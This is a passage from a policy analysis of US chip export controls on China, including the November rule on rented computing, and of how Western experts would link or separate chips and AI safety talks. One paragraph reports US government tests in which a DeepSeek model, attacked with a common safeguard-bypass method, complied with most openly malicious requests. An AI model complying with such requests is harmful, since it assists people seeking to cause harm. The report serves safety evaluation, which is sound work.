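On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The US government tightened its chip controls again six days later.

The timing probably owed something to growing calls in America for tighter controls, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. Before the rule, she adds, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia's top chips by the hour in Malaysia, Thailand and elsewhere.

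The first of the rule's two main parts limits how much processing performance a data centre may rent out before its chip suppliers need a licence. The limit is 12 million units, or roughly 760 H200 chips at about 15,800 units each. It applies to customers from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, including companies whose ultimate parent is based there. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the count includes access through linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large order between connected sites. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see, are exempt if operators report them.

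The second part requires a licence to send covered chips to five countries where the Bureau considers diversion likely: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also formally rescinds the Biden administration's unenforced worldwide caps.

Brazil and Indonesia, both founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, now have more reason to share Beijing's complaint about chip controls, because their data centres must wait for US approval of chip shipments, whoever the customers are.

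Operators that already supply significant computing to Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Xi received Trump, so the period ends around 17 February 2027.

### What Beijing threatened

China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both responded on 17 November. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the controls "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they went against what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said China would take countermeasures, which it did not specify, "should the US side insist on going its own way", and asked Washington to return to resolving differences through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*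 (2026).

These responses were stronger than a routine protest. In October, after Washington banned government agencies from using DeepSeek, the Foreign Ministry objected to the "overstretching" of national security. Guo repeated that complaint in November, but this time the Commerce Ministry also threatened to act. Neither ministry mentioned the AI dialogue in its published remarks. The Commerce Ministry's threat concerned the trade relationship and came with a request for more talks.

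Beijing had responded to another American move in the same way a day earlier, after the United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI supply chains. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the leaders' meeting, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, then said that the two sides were in communication about the meeting, according to China News Service (2026). The Chinese government did not pull out of Shenzhen over either move.

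### Shenzhen and the missing session

Xi met Trump for about an hour on the afternoon of 19 November. He had greeted Trump at the airport in person, which Ng says he had never done for a foreign leader. Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting does not mention chips. Xi's remarks in it come very close to a policy of compartmentalisation. He says the two countries should lengthen their list of areas for cooperation, shorten their list of problems, and constructively manage any differences they cannot resolve for now.

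The account's one real warning is about Taiwan. Xi asks the American side to "do the right thing" to avoid major setbacks in the relationship. China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan in 2024, and in 2026 Taiwan was the only issue on which Xi hinted at consequences for the relationship as a whole. On trade, he asked only for more communication.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about AI and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Earlier that day, Trump had told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. The Chinese account of the bilateral meeting does not describe any specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules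 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The phrase "minimum guardrails" therefore comes from Trump's account alone, and the public does not know what the guardrails would be.

It is unclear whether the session due in November took place. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still pending on 17 November, and nobody had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December there was no public sign that officials had met or that either government had cancelled the session. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may regard the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises Bessent's speech as announcing "a new Shenzhen dialogue" on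 super intelligence.

If the session slipped, the delay would be the first event in four years to fit the condition claim reasonably well, because it would have followed a tightening within days. The evidence would still fall short. No official has blamed the chip rule, and Bessent spoke on 20 November as though cooperation on AI was going well. Washington could just as easily have caused the delay. But Beijing took weeks to explain its freeze on arms control talks in 2024, so a short silence does not rule out a quiet refusal.

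### Why the licensed chips have hardly moved

Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. If they all bought their full quotas, China would receive 750,000 chips. A single buyer could import about a hundred times as much processing power as the November rule lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese customers without a licence. But in July a US trade official said very few of the chips had been delivered to China and Hong Kong, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them, according to Stan.

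Bessent told CNBC that there was a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne, while the Fudan research assistants blamed the American terms. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the customs blockade matters most, because a company has little reason to order chips that its own government will not let in. The authorities had treated the H20 similarly the year before.

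Chinese companies had two other reasons not to order the H200. Until November, they could rent better American chips in Malaysia without paying import costs or annoying officials in Beijing. After Washington's reversals over the H20, they also had to consider that the supply of H200s might suddenly stop. The November rule largely removes the first reason. If H200 orders stay low once the rented computing runs out, that will be much stronger evidence that Beijing does not want the chips.

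Beijing's conduct suggests that it does not badly want to buy finished American chips. It fears that Chinese companies would stop buying from Huawei if they could easily get Nvidia's products. In 2025 it asked instead for high-bandwidth memory. So China most wants relief on memory and chipmaking tools, but Washington has been least willing to ease controls when doing so would help Chinese chipmakers.

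This makes trading chips for safety cooperation harder than it looks, because an American negotiator who offered more H200s would be offering chips that Chinese customs turns away. Beijing may also be refusing them to get better chips or terms, rather than out of indifference. Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line", which suggests that someone had been asking for more. Alibaba and ByteDance might well differ from the government on how much they want relief from the controls.

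The effect of easing the controls remains largely untested. Washington changed the rules for the H20 and the H200, but very few chips reached Chinese laboratories. If the controls hinder safety cooperation by limiting researchers' access to compute, neither change could have helped. If they hinder it by making American intentions look hostile, the H200 rule might have helped a little, though requiring payment to the US government made it a poor gesture of goodwill.

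### What else could explain the pattern

There are only four usable cases, and in each one the two governments were dealing with much larger matters. A change of administration can explain why the dialogue lapsed in 2025, and a successful summit can explain why it returned in 2026. The October 2023 case is the least affected by such matters, because there was no trade truce to protect. Even then, Beijing had reasons to want a calm meeting at Woodside, after a year in which relations had been at their worst in decades.

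China does not need to withhold safety talks to put pressure on Washington, because it can withhold rare earths. Its threat to do so won the suspension of the Entity List rule within weeks. Withholding the talks would not work well anyway, since a boycott hurts only if the other side badly wants the meeting, and Trump says he will not accept strong regulation of AI. The talks may therefore have survived because AI safety is poor leverage, which would make their survival weak evidence of how much Beijing resents the controls. Biden wanted the dialogue more, so a boycott would have had more effect under him, but Beijing did not try it then either.

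The dates may also make the case against the condition claim look stronger than it is, because governments choose when to tighten controls. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the Commerce Department had been told to avoid tough export measures that might upset trade talks with China. If Washington held back the controls most likely to cause a rupture, the record includes only those Beijing was willing to tolerate. The November rule is some evidence against this, because it came out just before a summit.

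The record is less informative about the claim that the controls are an obstacle to cooperation. The two governments' agreements on AI have expanded slightly as the controls have tightened, from a day of talks in Geneva to a sentence about nuclear weapons, and then to a standing dialogue and an incident channel. These agreements are still shallow. The two countries might have exchanged test results by now if Washington had never restricted chips, but there are other plausible reasons for the lack of depth, including Trump's dislike of regulation. Beijing is no keener than Trump on some of the strictest ideas. In September it dismissed the AI industry's own proposal to slow down as fearmongering, Stan reports.

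The next few months may make the two claims even harder to tell apart. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January, about five weeks before the deadline for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. The AI dialogue is now part of the trade consultations. If those break down over chips, rare earths or tariffs, the AI talks could stop too, even if nobody in Beijing decided to make AI safety cooperation conditional on the controls.

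## How Western governments and experts have answered

Chinese officials have kept talking about AI safety while objecting to the chip controls, and Western governments have to decide how closely to link the two issues. American experts disagree. Some would tighten the controls so that Washington negotiates from a stronger position. Others would consider easing them in return for commitments on safety. Many of those who work on dialogues with China would keep chips out of the safety talks.

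### Tighten the controls and bargain from ahead

McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks Chinese leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear terrorists with powerful AI models. He therefore expects them to refuse any limit that would keep them from catching up, or to accept it and then break it. He also says Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

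McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude:

- Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and does not turn its new abilities against the United States.
- Washington could tighten the controls until its lead is so large that Beijing wants an agreement.
- Washington could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten both governments.

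He thinks tightening the controls is the only responsible option, because loosening them would make American security depend on China's goodwill, and waiting would make it depend on a disaster. He puts the American lead at eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. He estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, but says China stays close because loopholes let it buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or make its own with American tools.

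The safety talks would continue during this "maximum pressure" campaign but would not cover export controls. McGuire does not expect the talks to produce an agreement soon. He thinks a much larger American lead in AI would eventually change Beijing's mind, because if China felt threatened by American AI, it would benefit from even modest limits on it. He also thinks China would be more likely to keep its word, since it would expect Washington's better models to help detect cheating.

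At the May 2026 summit, Bessent also tied the talks to the American lead and called it "of utmost importance" to keep that lead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Domino Theory reports that he doubted the two governments would be having these discussions if China were equally far ahead. But he did not say how much of the American lead he attributed to the chip controls, and his government had opened the way for H200 sales four months earlier.

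The American AI company Anthropic made a longer version of the argument in *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, the day of the main talks in Beijing. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has closed the loopholes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage. It also argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

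The memo cites evidence that Chinese developers do less about safety. Only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In US government tests that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

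Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict. In its preferred scenario, Chinese AI firms win hardly any customers outside a small group of autocracies, which would help Anthropic's sales whether or not it made AI safer. The company's motives do not affect the test results, but they are a reason for more caution about its judgement that a large lead is good for safety. Jack Clark, one of its founders, has been more positive about Chinese safety work. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports him saying that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations of extreme risks had produced results similar to Anthropic's.

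### Whether a larger lead would bring Beijing to an agreement

The pressure argument depends on the controls widening the American lead, but so far the lead seems to have narrowed. China Daily reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. These percentages do not show how many months behind the Chinese models are, and Chinese laboratories can raise their scores through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

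McGuire replies that the controls constrain China more as AI needs more chips. He debated this with Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, on *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a podcast Mallaby hosted. McGuire said that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and would be seventeen times worse in two years under Huawei's own plans. He also expected Huawei to make at most 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year. The November rule on rented computing closes one of the loopholes he complained about, so the next year or two should show whether he is right.

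It is less clear that a country far behind will bargain. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, points out that China appears to be racing towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. He thinks this is the better guide to how China will behave on AI.

The Soviet record only partly supports McGuire's argument. He notes that nuclear talks achieved nothing before the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the hotline and a partial test ban followed within nine months. The United States had several times as many warheads then, so a weaker rival can accept a hotline and a test ban that binds both sides. But the Soviet Union kept building up its arsenal, and accepted limits on long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had nearly caught up. The 1963 agreements also came after a crisis, and McGuire does not want to wait for one.

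Washington would also have to accept limits on its own AI, since McGuire expects Beijing to negotiate in order to get those limits. A government with a two-year lead has little reason to accept them. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September, and a longer lead would not obviously make him or a successor more willing.

Anthropic's claim that a lead over China allows more time for safety has a similar weakness, because even a long lead would not end the competition between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a mathematical model of AI races in which extra competitors increase the danger under some conditions and reduce it under others. The model supports his doubt only indirectly, because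 it is about the number of competitors, while Anthropic's claim is about the size of the lead.

Ding's stronger argument is that the controls could weaken US influence over how future agreements are verified. Those agreements might rely on monitoring features inside AI chips. The United States could influence the design of these features while China depends on American chips, but not if the controls push Chinese developers onto chips from Huawei. Ding accepts that the controls might be worth this loss, but criticises Anthropic for not acknowledging it. He also thinks AI will take a decade or more to change economies and armies, which would give China time to build its own chip industry. A reader replied that his post hardly discusses how quickly AI might improve. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, China would have far less time.

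### Triolo's objection

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects to Anthropic's memo on diplomatic grounds. Domino Theory quotes him as saying that the memo doesn't explain how deeper safety engagement would survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks describing Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue harder. His objection doesn't depend on the interest that consultants to international companies have in calmer relations with China.

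The Chinese state press reacted much as Triolo would have predicted. Two weeks after the memo, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (Liang and Hu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called it "inexplicably ill-timed". But by then the Foreign Ministry had confirmed that the two governments would hold an AI dialogue, and the first session took place in September. The memo damaged the mood but did not stop the talks. However, it came from a company, and a government that adopted the memo's whole programme might get a different response.

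Triolo predicts that the exchanges would be less open, a change outsiders could not easily observe. For example, a Chinese laboratory that expects Washington to treat its progress as theft has good reason to keep its test methods private, because they might help American officials argue that it copied a model.

McGuire does not think hostility rules out cooperation. He reminded Mallaby that the United States had quietly cooperated with the Soviet Union on "permissive action links", devices that require a code before anyone can arm a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to keep thieves and rogue officers from using the other's bombs, although they opposed each other almost everywhere else. McGuire would like something similar with China on AI. The example fits the technical exchanges that Triolo wants to protect. It shows that such cooperation can survive a rivalry, but not whether more pressure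 would improve it.

### Ease the controls in return for a safety pact

Mallaby supported the chip controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023 but had changed his mind by 2026. He now thinks Washington chose the wrong priority by treating China as the main danger instead of working with it to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. He believes the controls made such cooperation much harder, because a government will not readily join a non-proliferation scheme run by a country that is denying it chips.

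His proposal is more cautious than his criticism. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally and that talks could begin while they remained. If a pact were within reach, he would consider loosening or removing them as a "sweetener". Under the pact, both governments would review models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would prohibit publishing the weights of dangerous models. He thinks other countries would have to accept the arrangement because none has an independent supply of chips and computing.

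He compares this to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under his proposal, the United States and China would supply AI to any country that wanted it, provided the country did not use it in a dangerous open form. China's AI documents do not make access conditional on such restraint.

Mallaby's optimism about Beijing comes largely from an eight-day book tour, on which he had about thirty conversations about AI. He said people kept raising safety unprompted, though friends in the Biden administration had led him to expect otherwise. But he mostly met academics and companies, including Huawei, which would benefit from looser chip controls. His Chinese translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted to do anything but speed up. Mallaby does not claim that a deal is certain, and his case for trying depends less on his trip than on the danger that a model with strong hacking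 abilities will become available to download, after which nobody could take it back.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that the nuclear comparison is weak because everyone can recognise a bomb, while the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes. McGuire objects that the two countries could limit open models without trading chips, because an easily made bioweapon threatens both. He also notes that the best open models are Chinese, so tighter controls would also slow the spread of dangerous models.

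The Wire China's interviewer raised a related problem. The head of one Chinese AI company had told Mallaby that he was unsure how long his firm could go on publishing its models' weights. If Beijing is going to restrict dangerous models for its own reasons, Washington would be making concessions for something it would have got anyway. Mallaby answered that China might restrict a model at home but allow its export, which could disrupt Western computer systems and leave Chinese ones safer. Beijing's self-interest might not prevent that, but this is a much narrower problem than the one his pact is meant to solve.

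### What a chips-for-safety deal would involve

Nobody has published draft terms for such a deal, so its parts have to be worked out from what each side controls. Four kinds of American concession and three kinds of Chinese commitment seem plausible:

| Who | What they hand over | Can the other side check? | What is left if the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licences for finished chips, such as the H200 | Yes, when the chips arrive | China keeps using the delivered chips for years |
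| United States | Computing rented from data centres abroad | Yes | Little: the provider can cut off access, though China keeps any models it has trained |
| United States | High-bandwidth memory | Yes | China keeps any memory it has received, including in Huawei's chips |
| United States | Chipmaking tools | Yes | Chinese factories keep the tools, though foreign firms can stop servicing them |
| China | Testing models before release | Partly: outsiders can test released models | Washington keeps what it has learned |
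| China | Keeping dangerous models' weights private | Mostly: a public release is visible, a secret transfer is not | China can publish at any time, and nobody can undo it |
| China | A limit on the size of training runs | Hardly, without inspectors or monitored chips | Nothing |

The United States can easily withdraw rented computing. McGuire told Mallaby that Washington could in principle "press a button" to cut off Chinese users of American clouds, whereas stopping chip exports takes a few years to have its full effect. But the risk of a cutoff gives Beijing a reason to refuse rented computing, and a cutoff works only if providers know who their customers are. Memory and chipmaking tools, which Beijing seems to want most, are hard for Washington to take back, and any deal on the tools would also need Dutch and Japanese agreement.

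Keeping model weights private is the easiest Chinese commitment to check, but Washington could not retrieve a model once it was released, even if it halted chip sales as punishment. A breach of the limit on training runs might do little harm at first, but Washington would probably not find out about it. American monitoring features inside the chips could help, but only if Beijing accepted them after the H20 dispute.

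Which side delivers first matters because neither trusts the other. If Washington sent the chips first, Beijing could take them and delay on safety. If Beijing restricted its open models first, it would have to trust a government that reversed its decision on the H20 within months. A later administration or Congress could also reverse any US promise, and members of Congress are already trying to write tougher chip limits into law.

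Delivery in stages would reduce the risk for both sides. Suppose Washington released 750,000 H200s, the number its existing approvals would allow, in ten equal batches, each conditional on China keeping its most dangerous models private. If a Chinese company published such a model after the fourth batch, China would keep 300,000 chips and lose the other 450,000. Beijing would have reason to prevent this as long as the remaining chips were worth more than publishing. After the tenth batch, China would have no more chips to lose, so Washington would need an open-ended supply agreement, which would work only while Chinese companies still preferred American chips.

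In his case for the trade, Mallaby argues that Washington would give up little by easing the controls because they have put China only about six months behind. But if they have harmed China so little, Beijing has little reason to offer much for their removal. If McGuire is right that they have harmed China a great deal, Beijing would offer more, but Washington would also give up more. A trade works only if easing the controls is worth more to Beijing than keeping them is to Washington. That is possible, since Beijing also resents the controls as an insult and American chipmakers would gain from the sales, but Mallaby's low estimate of the controls' effect does not by itself show that this is so.

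### Why the idea has so few supporters

Singer thinks Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain that would broadly ease AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, Singer's co-director at the Carnegie Endowment's China AI Initiative, argues that a half-hearted concession to another country would not work, because AI safety is a changing problem and only people who want to solve it can make progress. If Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

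This is a good argument about research and testing. An official can order a laboratory to hold a safety test but can't easily make its engineers look hard for failures, and a foreign government could hardly tell whether they had. The argument is weaker for keeping weights private, because a company that withholds a dangerous model reluctantly protects the public as well as one that does so willingly. Mallaby's pact depends mainly on promises of this kind, though a reluctant government may look away when its companies break the rules.

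Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander also reject a trade. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), they write that Washington should not even contemplate letting China have better chips in return for limits on its open models. They fear that Beijing would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, with safety as a pretext. Offering chips would ease that suspicion, but it would also turn a technical exchange into a negotiation, and they think the two countries lack the trust for one.

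### Keep chips out of the safety talks

Singer, Sheehan and the two Brookings writers would all keep chip controls out of AI safety talks, though their aims differ somewhat. McGuire would also confine the talks to safety, but unlike the others, he wants much tighter chip controls as a way of getting agreements in the talks.

Singer proposes limiting the agenda to extreme risks, beginning with how to test models for them. The two sides could compare red-teaming methods, but should not share the prompts that get models to reveal sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge that developers put into models. He wants American officials to consult the leading AI companies, which know the technology best, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

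Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its AI safer because it thought this served its own security, regardless of what the other did. Officials and experts would meet to exchange warnings and testing methods, and to learn how seriously the other side takes each risk. He does not think the Americans should take a Chinese official's word that his government tests for a danger, but he thinks that in a long enough conversation they could usually tell whether the Chinese side had thought hard about that danger. He would welcome binding agreements, but the approach does not depend on them.

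Sheehan accepts that some safety methods also make models more capable, and suggests weighing each method's safety gain against its capability gain. An intervention that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can reliably measure "25 per cent safer", but the rule is a useful alternative to treating all shared technology as a gift. Sheehan also thinks Washington could learn from China's experience of regulating AI. Chinese regulators, for example, combine mandatory testing and registration with technical standards written by experts from industry, academia and government.

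MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most detailed rules for the talks. They would begin with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Export controls, limits on open models, and Chinese access to the best American models would stay off the agenda. They want senior officials and technical experts in both delegations, to avoid repeating the mismatch in Geneva. In return for the exclusion of chips, they ask that American officials not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese AI can do.

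Some experts take the 2024 US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons as their model, because neither president made his commitment depend on the other's. They say the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the commitments.

Others involved in the talks have also suggested starting modestly. Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing" about AI incidents, starting partly with public information, and James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects arms control as a framework for now, according to China Daily. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Triolo has a more ambitious goal, a crisis mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft, but they think this is more than the next phase can deliver.

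Compartmentalisation has its own weaknesses. An agenda without chips lets Washington tighten the controls while Beijing has no way of raising them in the talks, though American officials may see such an agenda as neutral. Compartmentalisation also limits what the talks can achieve. If the main danger is that both countries are racing, exchanging testing tips will not slow them down, and Sheehan himself says that safety in parallel may prove insufficient. American motives can also look suspect. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials who defended the talks as a way to learn about Chinese AI, spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to "exploit" them. Chu was once the export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing.

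Some American politicians worry that China would exploit AI talks, but opinion does not divide along party lines. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them because he thought the two leading AI countries needed some international agreement. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department official, was open to the idea but wanted details.

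Efforts to keep talks on one subject separate from disputes over another have also failed before. Kimmel recalls that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese army did not answer when the American defence secretary called on an emergency telephone line. China could suspend a separate AI agenda or ignore an incident channel in the same way. However, none of Kimmel's examples was about chips, and disputes over Taiwan have disrupted more dialogues than export controls have.

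### What former negotiators think can work

Kimmel surveyed two small groups while working at GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. Seven respondents were former US officials who took part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six took part in unofficial dialogues on AI safety. He asked them to rate twelve possible topics for government talks from 1 to 5 on value (how important the topic was for reducing serious AI risks) and feasibility (the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on it).

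Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible:

| | Former officials (7) | Unofficial dialogue participants (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Above 50 per cent for only two of the twelve topics | Higher on nearly every topic |
| Value | Broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable | Saw the topics as more urgent |

The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, four areas scored highest: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from AI models; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and a return to nuclear risk. All but nuclear risk are threats that neither government wants and that specialists can discuss in technical terms. He recommends that a working group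 start with easy exchanges of information and build from there.

The survey gives some support to the narrow agendas of Singer and the Brookings writers, but thirteen people are too few for fine distinctions. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by more than half a point. Kimmel found most of his respondents through his own professional contacts, with some referrals in the second group. The former officials were all American, and Chinese negotiators might have ranked the topics differently or wanted to add chips to the list.

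The difference between the two groups is still informative because it fits their experience. Participants in unofficial dialogues have seen Chinese and Western scientists agree on red lines, while the officials have seen Beijing suspend talks and seen agreements fail. Kimmel cites a 2015 promise by both governments not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. It soon broke down, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

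### European governments and other partners

European governments have had less to bargain with, because American companies design the leading chips. The Netherlands is the main exception, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. In September 2023, the Dutch government began requiring export licences for some of ASML's machines, without naming China in the rules. That month, the European Union and China discussed AI at a ministerial dialogue on digital policy in Beijing. France, which has no comparable technology to withhold, issued a joint statement with China on AI governance in May 2024, about a week before the Geneva talks.

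These cases and Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit look like compartmentalisation. They are weaker evidence than the American case that compartmentalisation works, because China mostly blames Washington for the controls and has good reason to stay on good terms with Europe.

Western governments have also excluded China from some safety work in ways that don't involve chips. In November 2024, they and several partners launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share testing methods, without China as a member. MacCarthy and Schonander regret this exclusion. Inviting a Chinese institute would address Chinese complaints about "exclusive groups" of this kind, but easing the chip rules would not.

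### What Washington did in 2024 and 2026

The Biden administration kept its technology controls out of the negotiations in Geneva and went on tightening them afterwards. A former official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China first gave the proposal for talks "a cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with the export controls. This is some of the best evidence that the controls delayed cooperation, although Beijing eventually agreed to the talks without any easing of them. The official was unsure whether Washington had persuaded the Chinese side or worn it down.

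This was close to McGuire's approach, but without the maximum pressure. Chinese companies could still rent American computing abroad and buy Nvidia's H20. McGuire has since called the lack of controls on the H20 an oversight.

American policy in 2026 has been less consistent. In its January rule on the H200, the Trump administration traded access to the chip for money and asked for nothing on AI safety. On Mallaby's podcast, McGuire called the administration's chip policy "incoherent" because it also described computing power as a strategic resource to keep from adversaries. Bessent then presented the May dialogue as a benefit of the American lead, which is an argument for pressure, while the H200 rule stayed in place.

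The talks have also moved away from the structure their supporters recommended. Kimmel wanted export controls to stay in the economic channel, where officials already discussed them, and MacCarthy and Schonander wanted any further dialogue on them to proceed separately. In September, however, AI was added to the trade consultations, China Daily reported.

On substance, Washington has kept AI safety cooperation separate from chip controls. In his New York speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the AI dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. Within days, the Commerce Department restricted rented computing. McGuire had expected nuclear weapons to be the only military area where both governments would insist on human control. If Beijing confirms Bessent's account of a wider agreement in Shenzhen, that forecast was too pessimistic.

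Bessent said after Shenzhen that the competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne, he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, and that he expected "the proper chip restrictions" to be in place. He also played down his earlier differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over how to restrict chips. There is no public sign that either the Biden or the Trump administration has offered to ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety.
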